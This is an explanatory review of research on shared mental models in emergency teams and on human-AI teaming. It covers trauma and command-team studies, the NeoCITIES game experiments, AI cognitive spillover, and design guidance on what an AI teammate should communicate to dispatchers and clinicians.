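The 18 teams with higher overall marks volunteered information about 2.8 times a minute, compared with 1.7 times for the other nine. Across all 27 teams, volunteering information had a correlation of 0.51 with the overall mark. Squaring that and adjusting for the small sample gives 23%, which is the share of variation in this one rating that is statistically associated with this one behaviour. With so few teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.75.

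The same behaviour had a correlation of only 0.09 with the five-part score, even though the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with each other. That is barely above the minimum of about 0.08 that the other two correlations allow. Unless one of the numbers is wrong, the finding therefore depends on small differences between two nearly identical ratings. The article is also inconsistent about the 23%, which its text links to the five-part score, while its table shows the strong correlation with the overall mark.

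Westli and colleagues tested ten correlations between markers of a shared model and the two ratings, and only two were significant. In one of these, teams that communicated the situation poorly got lower five-part scores. Contrary to the theory, teams that did more to support one another, which includes anticipating colleagues' needs, also scored lower on the five-part measure. Westli and colleagues suggest that people may need support because they are overloaded, in which case frequent help would partly reflect overload.

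The researchers also acknowledge that cause and effect could run the other way, because a team that is coping well has more attention to spare for teamwork. They chose the recordings from more than 100 partly for sound quality, which may have favoured teams that spoke clearly. The clinicians rated the same recordings in which the psychologists counted behaviours, so a team that sounded organised may have received higher ratings for its clinical care.

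Johnsen, Westli and colleagues (2017), in *High-performing trauma teams*, found a similar correlation, 0.48, between how often the team leader volunteered information and the quality of care, but they re-analysed the same 27 recordings, so this is not independent confirmation. Their paper is more useful for explaining the mechanism. They call volunteering information "push" and asking for it "pull", and describe the anticipation ratio, which is the number of times members pass on information divided by the number of requests. A team that passes on 30 items and makes 10 requests has a ratio of 3. If it passes on 40 items and makes only 5 requests once the patient deteriorates, the ratio rises to 8. Researchers treat a rise under pressure as a sign of a shared model, because members are supplying what others need without being asked.

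Evans, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Examining non-technical skills for ad hoc resuscitation teams*, reviewed 61 articles and warned that observation is only a proxy for what a team knows. Twenty-two of the articles did not define their key terms, and some treated shared mental models and situation awareness as the same thing. Two studies that both report a benefit from "shared mental models" may therefore have measured different things. The review itself repeats the 23% figure as a result about indicators of shared mental models in general.

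A recent experiment, *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, measured similarity more directly. The 186 members of 29 trauma teams from six hospitals answered questions about who was responsible for which tasks and how the team should communicate. Their answers became more similar after a day of simulation training, whether the training used checklists or treatment algorithms. This suggests that trauma teams can improve their shared understanding quickly, although the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. It also doesn't show whether greater similarity led to better care.

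### Command teams and control rooms

At a large incident, officers from the fire, police and medical services form a command team on the scene. In the Netherlands, they meet briefly, agree on actions and return to their own units to carry them out, then meet again with new information. Many of the officers have rarely or never worked together. Van der Haar studied 47 of these teams in realistic exercises and measured how similarly members understood what the response required at that moment, which is closer to situation awareness than to a mental model.

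Teams whose members had a more similar understanding took better actions at the scene. Building on one another's contributions was linked to a more similar understanding only in teams whose members also questioned and challenged what they heard. Officers who politely add facts to a mistaken picture can leave the meeting with different versions of it. A direct question may expose the difference.

A second study from the same project, *Evolving team cognition* (van der Haar, Li and colleagues, 2015), followed 32 command teams through their first two meetings. The 152 officers had each dealt with an average of 13 real emergencies. The researchers expected teams whose members' understanding grew more similar to outperform those where it stayed the same or diverged. Teams with growing similarity tended to do better than teams with stable similarity, but not better than teams whose members diverged.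 One possible reason is that officers learn different things while they are with their units. A fire officer who has just found a leaking tank should have a different picture from the police officer until the two talk. Falling similarity could then mean that the team is learning, while unchanged similarity could mean that nobody has noticed anything new.

The order in which officers share information may also matter. Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018), in *Information sharing and decision-making in multidisciplinary crisis management teams*, recorded 12 teams of fire, police and medical officers. Each team spent about three hours on a simulated traffic incident at the Port of Rotterdam, with casualties and leaking chemicals. The researchers distinguished sharing facts from sharing interpretations, among other distinctions. They found that high-performing and low-performing teams differed in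 the order of these contributions, but the total amount of sharing did not predict performance. Because the study was exploratory and included only 12 teams, other researchers would need to test this finding.

Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004), in *Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance*, observed 14 nuclear power plant crews during monitoring, routine procedures and nonroutine situations. Better and worse crews behaved similarly during monitoring and routine procedures. In nonroutine situations, they differed significantly in how they collected information and developed a shared model. Because the researchers observed the activities that build a shared model, the study is better evidence about how crews adapt together than about how closely members' knowledge matched beforehand. This pattern fits the idea that shared understanding matters most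 when procedures offer less help.

In *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) coded how 14 control crews (61 operators) talked during the first 15 minutes of a simulated emergency. The better crews had fewer recurring patterns of interaction, and their patterns were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back and forth. Weaker crews let the written protocol determine how they interpreted the event, whereas stronger crews used it as a tool and also interacted in ways it did not prescribe. The difference in the number of patterns was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), and all the operators were men from one plant.

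These results and the trauma studies are both consistent with teams doing better when members get what they need without a long conversation, even though the better trauma teams volunteered more information. When a nurse calls out the patient's blood pressure before anyone asks, that one message replaces a question and an answer.

### What a commander recognises

A team can share a lot of information that doesn't help anyone decide. The psychologist Gary Klein gave an influential account of what experts do use. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. Most commanders described recognising the kind of situation they were in and acting on the first plan that seemed workable, rather than comparing options as the researchers had expected. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*.

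On his account, a commander who recognises a situation as typical also knows which cues matter, what to expect next, what goal is realistic and what action usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. If the action fails this check, the commander changes it or moves on to the next one that comes to mind. If events don't unfold as expected, the commander reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

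In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant could not explain this and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed into the basement, where the main fire was.

The lieutenant noticed the mismatch firsthand. If the only person to feel the heat through the floor had been a firefighter told only to spray the kitchen, that firefighter might not have thought it worth reporting. If the lieutenant had also said that this was a kitchen fire and should die down quickly, the firefighter would have known that a hot floor was important. So the crew needs to know what the commander thinks is happening, what should happen next and what would show that the commander is wrong. It doesn't need to know which other plans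 the commander considered, and often there were none.

Evans and colleagues note in their 2021 review that resuscitation decisions are also often recognition-primed, with little room for deliberation. They recommend situation reports in which a member says what they see, what they think it means and where they think the case is heading. They add that a team can match patterns better than one person because its members have seen more cases between them. That advantage depends on members having different experience. A paramedic and a surgeon may recognise different problems from the same signs, and the team benefits only if both speak up.

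Klein's account explains what would be useful to share, but it doesn't show that teams that share this knowledge perform better. It also relies on what commanders remembered about their own thinking, often long after the incident.

### Is team cognition in the heads or in the interaction?

The studies so far mostly assume that a team's understanding consists of what its members know, and that more similar knowledge leads to better coordination. Nancy Cooke, the psychologist who proposed several of the accuracy scores for teams, came to reject this as a general account. She and her colleagues developed a rival theory, *interactive team cognition*, which holds that team cognition is an activity, that it can't be separated from the situation where it happens, and that researchers should study it in the team as a whole instead of adding up its members' knowledge.

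Suppose an ambulance crew finds a locked front door. The paramedic radios the dispatcher, who asks the caller, and the caller says the back door is open. A test a minute earlier would have shown that neither the paramedic nor the dispatcher knew how to get in. In Cooke's view, this exchange was the team's cognition, and a team is good at it if the right question reaches the right person quickly.

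One argument for this view is that teams can keep improving with practice after their members' knowledge has levelled off. Van der Haar cites two experiments, the flight experiment and one by Cooke and colleagues, in which teams' knowledge of the task did not change over time. If performance rises while knowledge stays the same, better interaction is a likely explanation.

Many of the findings fit both theories. In the flight experiment, good teamwork accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance. A defender of shared models can say that the models produced the teamwork, while Cooke's side can say that the teamwork itself mattered, not the models. Effect sizes don't show which factor matters more either, because they come from different sets of studies. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, cite a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing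 and team performance, which is close to the pooled figures for team cognition. *Understanding teamwork in rapidly deployed interprofessional teams in intensive and acute care* cites an analysis in which healthcare teams that engaged in teamwork processes were 2.8 times more likely to perform well.

Some of the emergency research supports the interactive view more than the researchers suggest. Westli and colleagues presented their results as evidence for shared mental models, but they measured interaction. The Rotterdam result about the order of sharing also fits Cooke's account well. So does the finding that command teams with diverging pictures did no worse than those with converging ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that similarity is what helps.

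Other results are hard to explain by interaction alone. Team cognition still predicted performance after DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had accounted for teamwork behaviour and cohesion, although cruder measures of behaviour would make cognition look more important. In van der Haar's study of 47 command teams, similar understanding predicted better actions. Some of Cooke's own earlier experiments also found that similarity helped. In one, 11 three-person crews flew a simulated drone and answered two questions during the task: how successful they expected to be and whom they would need to communicate with. The similarity of their answers correlated at 0.72 with mission results, though with 11 crews the true correlation could be as low as 0.2. In another experiment, with 36 student teams, the correlation was 0.35.

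A fair test would change either the team's shared knowledge or its communication while holding the other steady. Researchers could cut the radio link for two minutes during an exercise. If coordination depends on matching knowledge, teams with similar models should keep coordinating, while teams that rely on good conversation should falter. Researchers could also give a team false or surprising information that no one's training covers. Similar models would then help less, and teams whose members question one another well should recover faster.

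Until someone runs such tests, it seems more plausible that emergency teams need both, at different moments. A crew of strangers has to start from what its members learned in training. Once the incident departs from what they expected, their understanding of it will differ, no matter how closely it matched at the start, and the team depends on someone pointing out the differences.

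## Does the link hold when one teammate is an AI?

In human teams, shared understanding and performance tend to rise together, at least moderately. But in an experiment published in 2021, adding AI agents to teams raised their scores in an emergency response game, while people's ratings of their team's shared understanding fell sharply. Those ratings measured impressions, and the agents could not speak, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether people and an AI benefit from compatible mental models. Later experiments came closer to testing what team members know, but their results were less clear.

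### An emergency game for three players

NeoCITIES is a computer simulation of emergency management in a fictional city. Researchers had long used it to study human teams. One player runs the hazmat (hazardous materials) response, another runs the police response, and a third runs the fire response. Each player has an investigator and two other units: a bomb squad and a chemical truck for hazmat, a squad car and a SWAT van for police, and an ambulance and a fire truck for fire.

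Events appear on the players' screens with a description and a countdown. A cigarette fire needs only the fire truck, but a tanker collision needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, so all three players have to respond. Units travel at different speeds, some events need them in a particular order, and the team loses points if time runs out. A unit finishes its job the moment it arrives, so the players only have to decide who sends which unit, where and when.

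*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) used a redesigned version in which software can take a role. The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $3 for 40 minutes. There were ten teams of three people, ten of two people and one AI agent, ten of one person and two agents, and ten of three agents. Every team faced the same events in the same order, in five rounds of about five minutes. People knew which roles the AI would play and could type messages to one another, but the agents did not use the chat.

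The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Across 200,000 practice runs, they earned reward for moving units closer to events that needed them. A single model learned all three roles. It received the position of every unit and event as a grid of numbers, and human players could see the same positions on a map.

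The scoring rewards speed. Each event has a difficulty from one to three. Its raw score is that difficulty multiplied by the share of the available time that passed before the last correct unit arrived, so a low raw score is good. The game then converts the team's total to a scale on which higher is better:

team score = 100 × (worst total − team's total) ÷ (worst total − best total + 1)

A team gets the worst total if it completes nothing and the best if it completes everything instantly. If the difficulties in a round add up to 19, the worst total is 19 and the best is 0. In that round, a team that uses 40% of the available time on every event has a total of 7.6 and a score of 57. If it halves its response times, its score rises to 76.

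### Higher scores, lower ratings

After the last round, people filled in a questionnaire about their team's shared knowledge, its environment (including trust) and its interaction. The answers gave each team a perceived team cognition score from 0 to 100.

| Team | Roles played by AI | Team score | Perceived team cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | None | Lowest | 74.82 |
| Two people, one agent | Hazmat | About double the all-human score | 43.78 |
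| One person, two agents | Hazmat and fire | About the same as with one agent | 43.00 |
| Three agents | All | Highest; mixed teams scored about 17% lower | No people to ask |

Perceived team cognition was therefore about 42% lower in mixed teams than in all-human ones. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 58%, but that is roughly the share that remained. Almost all of the drop came with the first AI agent. No type of team improved significantly over the five rounds, so the mixed teams did not catch up in 25 minutes of practice.

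McNeese and colleagues also gave each team a situation awareness score out of five, which the game calculated from the movements of its units. A team could earn up to three points for how many of the units it sent were needed at the event, and up to two for how close together they arrived. The all-human teams again did worst, and the other three types did not differ significantly. The researchers did not use SAGAT's method of pausing the game to ask players what was happening. A team could get full marks by sending the right vehicles promptly, whatever its members understood, and the measure overlaps so much with the team score that it adds little independent evidence.

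The abstract also concludes that perceived team cognition did not predict performance. In the analysis, though, the three parts of the questionnaire together accounted for 94% of the variation in scores. The relationship was the opposite of what was expected, with teams with higher ratings scoring lower. This is because the analysis pooled all 30 teams that included people, and the all-human teams had higher ratings but lower scores than the mixed teams. Whether a team included an AI would therefore have predicted its score well on its own.

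To find out whether feeling understood helps a team, researchers need to compare teams of the same type. They could check, for example, whether the all-human teams with the highest ratings outscored the other all-human teams. With only ten teams of each type, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, which is larger than most correlations researchers have found in human teams.

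### Fast, silent and well practised

The questionnaire asked people to rate statements such as "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills". An agent that does not use the chat demonstrates no listening skills, so a low rating was accurate. Participants who worked with two agents had nobody to talk to. McNeese and colleagues did not include a team of three people in which one person could not use the chat. Without that comparison, their results cannot show how much of the drop came from working with an AI rather than with a teammate who never answers.

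The game also suited the agents. People prepared by reading a training page and watching short videos, whereas the model had 200,000 practice runs. The software received all the relevant information as data, and the scoring rewarded quick reactions. In a real emergency, a caller may give the wrong address or describe a cardiac arrest as a faint, and the crew's work begins on arrival.

McNeese and colleagues suggest that the mixed teams may also have succeeded because a silent teammate pushes people to watch the map and time their actions to fit the agent's. That is plausible, and in a game scored on speed, typing messages also takes time away from sending vehicles. But the scores rose in an odd pattern. The first agent roughly doubled the team's score, the second added almost nothing, and the third raised it by about 20%. The first agent always played hazmat, so if that was the hardest role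 for people, replacing that player could explain the first gain. The researchers argue that the choice of role didn't matter because each role had equal responsibility, but they could have tested this by rotating the agent through the roles.

The best teams consisted of three copies of one AI model, which had learned every role and received the same picture of the city. Their mental models were at least as similar as any other team's, and were also accurate for this task. These results therefore don't show that shared knowledge is useless, but they don't prove that it helps either, because the agents' speed could explain the scores equally well. People who cite the experiment as a case of high performance without shared understanding are relying on the ratings alone.

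The experiment also predates language-model teammates. McNeese and colleagues wrote that AI team members often did not use natural language because the software for processing it was unreliable. Emergency centres now use software that converses with callers. The finding that people felt that a silent agent understood them poorly may therefore not apply to a dispatcher who can ask the software what it has heard and get an answer.

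### Testing what members know

Schelble and colleagues used NeoCITIES again in *I See You* (2022), this time measuring the similarity of team members' mental models as well as team performance. They compared all-human teams with teams that had one or two agents, and gave players either a little or a lot of spatial information. Teams with agents again outperformed all-human teams, and those with two agents did best.

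When players had more spatial information, mental models tended to be more similar in teams with agents and less similar in all-human teams. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but the researchers could not establish either trend on its own. Scores rose with the number of agents, whereas similarity depended on the combination of spatial information and team type, so similarity does not obviously explain the scores.

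If the agents were silent, people could work out an agent's plans only from where it sent its vehicles, which would explain the trend in the mixed teams. Players' written answers fit this explanation. They indicated that good spatial information started team cognition sooner, made shared models more accurate and made the agent easier to understand. The opposite trend in all-human teams is harder to explain. Perhaps people who can see everything on a map talk less, and so miss what their teammates are planning.

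*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, summarises another experiment by Schelble and colleagues, which compared the same three mixes of people and agents. Team cognition developed step by step as members worked together, and teams with agents needed to communicate clearly about goals and focus their discussion on actions. In an emergency team, "I'm sending the ambulance to the north entrance" would meet both needs better than a general remark about progress.

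The survey adds that the researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they could learn. This is a basic problem for similarity scores in mixed teams. A team of one person and two agents has no second person to compare with the first, so a score has to be based on something other than members' answers, such as the researchers' own account of how the agents work.

Some of the difference between human and mixed teams may come from people's beliefs about their teammate. *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (2023) describes an experiment in which Schelble and colleagues used a different simulation, IIHAT. Fifteen teams had three human members, and another fifteen had two participants and an apparent AI agent operated by a person. Each team played fifteen rounds, and the researchers used Pathfinder to score the similarity of each pair's mental models from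 0 to 1. They found that seeing a teammate as artificial affected the development of shared mental models and perceived team cognition. No real AI was involved, so an AI's technical limits can't be the cause. But a person imitating software may act more stiffly or say less than an ordinary teammate, in which case participants would have been responding to that as well as to the label.

Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, looked more directly at compatibility. They varied whether the members of a three-member human-AI team with a chain of command had compatible models. Incompatible models put the agents at odds and made their joint activity worse. This supports the view that compatibility still matters when some members are AI, though the study used a decision-making task rather than an emergency.

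### How an AI changes the people around it

The studies so far look at whether an AI shares its human teammates' understanding. An AI can also change the understanding those teammates share with one another. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this in two experiments, neither about emergencies.

In the first study, 97 people used ChatGPT-4o to write replies to five customer complaints. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be either warm and empathetic or formal and precise, which changed the words it used. For instance, "sorry" was common in the warm version and "regarding" in the formal one. Each participant then spent about five minutes discussing the task face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

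People tend to repeat words such as "response" after any task of this kind, so Riedl and colleagues compared each person's speech with the words ChatGPT had shown them and with the words it had shown someone in the other group. On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words that the speaker had been shown and 2.79 that the other person had been shown. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances.

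People can also borrow a word without adopting the idea behind it. Participants wrote down which strategies a customer service team should use, before and after working with ChatGPT, and these answers come closer to describing a mental model than their word choice does. The main comparison found no significant difference between the two groups' later answers, but the answers were short and varied a lot, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

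The second experiment put 69 people in 20 teams. Each team had 40 minutes on a video call to work out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every five to seven minutes, a voice that the researchers introduced as an AI assistant gave a clue. The clues were prerecorded, so the voice could not respond to anyone. Some teams got helpful clues, while others got useless or false ones. The voice sounded either human or robotic.

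Teams talked more about a topic right after the assistant mentioned it, and they also picked up its vocabulary. One team called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first fifteen minutes. The assistant then gave an unhelpful clue containing the word "gems", and the team used that word for all of its next eight mentions. Across all teams, use of the assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points after it spoke. The rise was largest, at 15 points, when the clues were helpful and the voice sounded human.

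The assistant affected people even though about 77% disagreed that it was part of their team. Those who received bad clues trusted it less and resisted its terms for the main parts of the puzzle, but still adopted its terms for minor parts. Riedl and colleagues conclude that the influence is largely unconscious.

Riedl and colleagues' evidence about shared mental models is weaker. After the puzzle, members rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers calculated how closely each team's ratings matched. Three members who all strongly disagreed with that statement would count as perfectly aligned, even though they had reported that their team had no strategies. McNeese and colleagues instead measured how positive such ratings were, but neither study tested what members knew.

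By this measure, teams that heard bad clues in a human voice were the least aligned, and those that heard them in a robotic voice were the most aligned. The researchers suggest that people found it easier to shut out the robotic voice and unite against it. But each group had only five teams, and every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether having one affected alignment. The reported test result also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, not the 0.041 in the paper, and the test treats the 69 members as separate cases although each team has only one alignment score.

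The finding about attention is the most relevant to emergency work. Suppose a caller says that her father fell over, and software labels the call "fall". He fell because his heart had stopped, but the dispatcher, the crew and the hospital may all start to discuss "the fall patient" and ask about injuries. Their mental models would become more similar and less accurate. Riedl and colleagues' results suggest that doubting the software would not fully protect the team. The researchers did not measure whether changes in attention or alignment affected team performance.

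### From game agents to language models

These experiments are difficult to generalise from because "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers reporting experiments on such teams. They sorted the teams into five types, based on features such as who depends on whom, who leads and how members communicate, and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. For example, a NeoCITIES agent controls its own vehicles and can deal with some events alone, whereas software that suggests questions to a dispatcher helps only if the dispatcher asks them. Fast reactions doubled a team's score in the game, but in the dispatcher's software they might only cause interruptions.

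Another review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. It found that researchers had focused on how teams divide up roles and develop shared mental models, and much less on how teams first form and how they improve over the long term. These last two stages matter in emergencies, because a crew may meet for the first time at the incident, and a dispatcher may use the same software every day for years.

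Wang and colleagues' review ends in 2024 and Hughes and Habli's search ended in April 2025, so neither reliably shows how many experiments now use current language models. None of the NeoCITIES or spillover experiments put a language model in an emergency team and measured both what members shared and how well they performed. *I See You* measured both, but with game-playing agents. Riedl and colleagues used a language model in their first experiment, but its participants worked alone on customer complaints.

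The agents that McNeese and colleagues tested did the job well but left people feeling that the team understood little together. A language model could have the opposite problem. If it acknowledges every message politely, people might rate it highly for listening even when it is no longer correctly tracking which ambulance is going where. That would be more dangerous than the error in the 2021 experiment, because a dispatcher who feels understood has less reason to check.

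## What must an AI teammate tell responders, and when?

Responders can correct an AI teammate only if they know what information it has taken in and what it is about to do. But following its messages takes attention that a dispatcher with a frightened caller on the line can't easily spare. Designers of aircraft automation faced this problem decades ago, and their requirements for joint work are still a useful starting point.

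### Requirements for joint work

Gary Klein, who had interviewed the fire commanders, later applied his ideas about teamwork to machines. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), he, Woods and colleagues argue that people who work together need to agree to do so, predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another and maintain common ground. The agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken and commits each party to repairing misunderstandings and giving notice before dropping out. If an AI monitoring the cardiac arrest call loses its audio feed and its part of the screen stays blank, the dispatcher may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

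In their examples from aviation, the automation was often working as intended. Airline pilots using flight management computers wondered what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Other systems compensated for ice on a wing without making this obvious to the crew. The crew might notice the problem only when the automation was close to the limit of what it could correct, and then take over late and unprepared.

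Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people, focus on three properties:

- *observability*: others can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it has registered about the team, the task and the surroundings
- *predictability*: its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own
- *directability*: others can change what it does.

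Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already called for observability and directability in *How to make automated systems team players*. Johnson and colleagues stress that observability, predictability and directability all apply to both the person and the AI. An AI in a dispatch room also has to pick up the dispatcher's signals, and its warnings are a way of directing the dispatcher.

Johnson and colleagues separate help that a team member can't do without from help that merely improves the work, such as a remark that it has started to rain. Most messages from an AI to a dispatcher are the second kind, since the dispatcher could handle the call alone. Johnson and colleagues recommend enough observability for the job rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. These design principles are based on experience and don't show whether a particular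 message improves a particular decision.

### Six kinds of message

The National Academies have listed what people may need to know about an AI teammate, including its status, assignments, goals and progress, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its next actions. The list is a research agenda and has not been tested as a design. For emergency work, it can be condensed into six kinds of message.

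| Kind of message | Example from the cardiac arrest call | When to send it |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has noticed | "Gasping reported" | When the dispatcher has not reacted to it |
| What it is doing | "Transcribing" | On the screen throughout, without a sound |
| What it intends to do | "Sending the crew: use back door" | While someone can still stop or change it |
| How sure it is | "Address is 15 or 50 Mill Lane" | When the doubt should change what someone does |
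| What it cannot see or hear | "Breathing not audible" | When someone might take silence for good news |
| A change in its state | "Audio lost, monitoring stopped" | Immediately |

An AI teammate's confidence is hard to express usefully. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19 physicians about a planned display for trauma teams. Seventeen wanted it to recommend interventions, and 15 wanted it to show the probability that the patient would receive one. In later interviews, one physician objected to the label "medium risk", asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" A message about confidence is more useful if it suggests an action, such as asking the caller to repeat the address. Only three of the 19 wanted the display to include the model's past performance. Responders still need that information, but training is a better time to learn it.

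Designers can easily forget to show what information the AI lacks. Mastrianni and colleagues' display marked findings as normal or abnormal but left out tests the team had not yet done. They suggest that listing these tests might have led clinicians to consider whether to wait for more information. Without such a list, a clinician who sees several normal results may assume the missing ones are normal too.

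A short reason can also help. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied with drone route-planning software twice as often when it showed them the reason for a proposed course change. Greater compliance is an improvement only if the new route is better, but a reason such as "gasping reported" also gives the dispatcher something to check.

### Closing the loop

In *closed-loop communication*, one person sends a message, the receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Suppose a dispatcher tells the crew to go to 15 Mill Lane and the paramedic repeats "fifty Mill Lane". The dispatcher hears the mistake and replies "one-five". Once the paramedic repeats the right number and the dispatcher confirms it, the address is common ground.

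Putting information on a shared screen doesn't show whether everyone has noticed it. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The brigade commander still called a staff officer to ask about it, because the display gave no sign of whether that officer had noticed. An AI that posts a warning in the corner of a dispatcher's screen leaves the same uncertainty. Even if the dispatcher taps to dismiss the warning, the tap doesn't show that they read or understood it.

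When the AI receives a message, it should repeat the content, not just display "understood". Poelitz and colleagues distinguish between asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding, and accepting the result before moving on. If the dispatcher corrects an address from 50 to 15, the AI has to update its own record, the note it sends to the crew, and any map it displays.

Closing the loop takes three messages instead of one, so teams should reserve it for information where a mistake would be serious and hard to spot. That includes addresses, drug doses and responsibility for requesting a second ambulance, but not routine transcript updates.

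### Volunteering information or waiting for a request

An AI that speaks only when asked will rarely interrupt, but a dispatcher can't ask about an event they don't know has happened. The better human trauma teams volunteered information more often. Nancy Cooke's group at Arizona State University ran a series of experiments that examined, among other things, whether people also volunteer information when working with an AI.

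*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated drone flight in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer worked together to photograph targets. In some teams, software took the pilot's role. Those teams did about as well on the overall mission as teams of three human novices but processed targets less efficiently. The software predates today's language models, so the result is a poor guide to how well a current system would communicate.

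In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues had two participants work with a supposed AI, played by a member of the research team. When conditions deteriorated, participants volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but they volunteered less to the "AI" and trusted it less. The experiment can't show whether lower trust made people share less, but it suggests that an AI may receive less information just as a case becomes harder. An AI teammate therefore needs to ask for the information it lacks rather than rely on people to volunteer it.

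### Do language models check that they have understood?

In 2004, Klein and colleagues wrote that few machines could really understand their teammates' signals. Language models can now follow most of what a caller says, but they may not check when they are unsure.

People check that they understand each other by asking what someone means, acknowledging what they heard or asking a follow-up question. Researchers call these *grounding acts* because they build common ground. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English teaching and persuasion. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to label the grounding acts in the experts' messages and in GPT-3.5's.

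On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of messages, while the model never asked one. Shaikh and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences between answers reduced grounding, perhaps because someone rating a single reply tends to prefer an answer over a clarifying question.

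Prompting the model to ask more questions only partly helped. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. But it still rarely asked clarifying questions, and their placement matched people's no better than chance. This matters in a dispatch room, where a badly timed question interrupts the work.

Those models are now several generations old, and newer tests have had mixed results. *DigitalCoach* (2026) compared people and language models as coaches for learners doing tasks on a computer. Instructions made up 63% of the models' contributions and 37% of the human coaches', while requests for information made up 2% of the models' and 7% of the human coaches'. The models also had trouble keeping track of the learner's screen and didn't point out mistakes unless the learner asked. A daughter giving chest compressions for the first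 time may not ask, because she may not know that she is doing something wrong.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely ask for clarification when wording is ambiguous. Speakers often seemed to be ambiguous on purpose, to keep the conversation short. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked whether they were right. Language models designed to reason through a problem asked more questions than other models. Asking few questions is therefore not always a fault. Acting first works well when a mistake is easy to undo, but not when it could send an ambulance to the wrong street.

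Asking more questions can also improve people's opinion of an AI without improving its work. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, cites earlier evidence that people trust an assistant more when it explains what it failed to understand and offers options. Evaluators should therefore check whether callers' answers change what the AI records or does.

### Information or recommendations?

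Mastrianni and colleagues later tested two kinds of AI support with 35 clinicians from six American health systems. The clinicians worked through 12 timed cases of injured children, based on real patients at one hospital. The researchers chose borderline cases, where support seemed most likely to matter. In each case, an audio recording averaging 91 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide what the child needed. The researchers analyzed two decisions per case, whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to operate on the brain or skull.

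Each clinician handled three cases without AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as a recorded voice reported them and highlighted anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision after the recording ended. The AI was simulated, and the researchers deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They excluded one clinician's answers because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* gives the percentages.

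| Support | Correct decisions | Odds of a correct decision, relative to no support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 1 |
| Information | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

The odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between cases and clinicians, so they can't be calculated directly from the percentages. Information with recommendations was significantly better than no support, while information alone was not. But the two forms of support did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations to information helps. Neither form significantly changed clinicians' speed.

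It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. When clinicians settled on an answer while the recording was still playing, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64% leaves out 16 decisions in which clinicians corrected a wrong answer once the recommendation appeared, but counting those as wrong still gives about 61%. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations. Some of the gain may therefore reflect chance, easier cases or greater care by clinicians who expected the AI to give its own answer.

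In about half of all decisions, clinicians chose their first answer after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. A recommendation made before the findings could still influence them, but it would rest on less information. A later one would be more accurate but more likely to arrive after the decision. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the AI could also estimate how long a missing result will take and how likely it is to change the recommendation. A surgeon could use these estimates to decide whether to wait for a scan.

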